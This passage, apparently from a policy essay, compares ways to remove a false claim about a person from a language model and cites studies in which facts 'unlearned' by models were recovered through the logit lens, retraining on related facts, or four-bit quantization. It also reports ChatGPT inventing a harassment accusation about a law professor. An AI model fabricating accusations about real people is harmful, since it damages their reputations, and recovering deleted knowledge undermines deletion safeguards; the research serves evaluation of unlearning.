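| Adding a correction to the prompt | The information available for an answer | The old association, which may return without the correction |
| Editing selected weights | Answers to the targeted question and related ones | The fact in other wordings or directions |
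| Further training to "unlearn" the fact | How readily the model produces it | Traces that an attacker can restore |
| Retraining without the person's data | All the weights | The same fact inferred from other sources, or a new invention |

Blocking a name is quick, but it affects everyone else with the same name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to write certain names, including that of Jonathan Turley, a law professor about whom it had earlier invented a harassment accusation. A correction in the prompt could work better for the applicant, and the GDPR already allows people to complete a record with a supplementary statement. But someone would have to make sure that every company using the model received the correction.

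Changing the weights can alter what a model says without removing every trace of a fact from its computation, even though it seems closer to real deletion. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used an editing method to delete facts from GPT-J and then tried to recover them, partly by applying the logit lens to the middle layers. Their limited set of guesses included the deleted answer 38% of the time.

Deeb and Roger (2024) tested unlearning by retraining a model on some of the facts it had supposedly lost and asking it about the others, which nobody could work out from the retaught ones. The model regained 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning, which indicates that unlearning had not removed the information.

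Even ordinary compression can reverse unlearning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that after unlearning with methods designed to preserve general abilities, models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. Rounding the weights to four bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run, raised that figure to 83%. Unlearning often makes only small changes to the weights, and a changed weight may round to the same value as the original.

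These experiments used open models and older methods, so newer techniques may hold up better. But they show that a developer can't confirm deletion just because the model fails to answer a few questions. Retraining from scratch is more convincing, but it is extremely expensive for a large model and helps only if the developer can find all the relevant data. It wouldn't specifically help a man whose conviction the model made up, because there may be no document to remove.

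A developer could still test whether the accusation comes back. Suppose it asks 10,000 varied questions about the applicant and none of the answers mentions a conviction. If the questions resemble those real users ask, the model probably mentions a conviction in fewer than about three of every 10,000 answers. The result would not cover an employer who gives the model a differently worded application, or someone who downloads the weights and trains them further.
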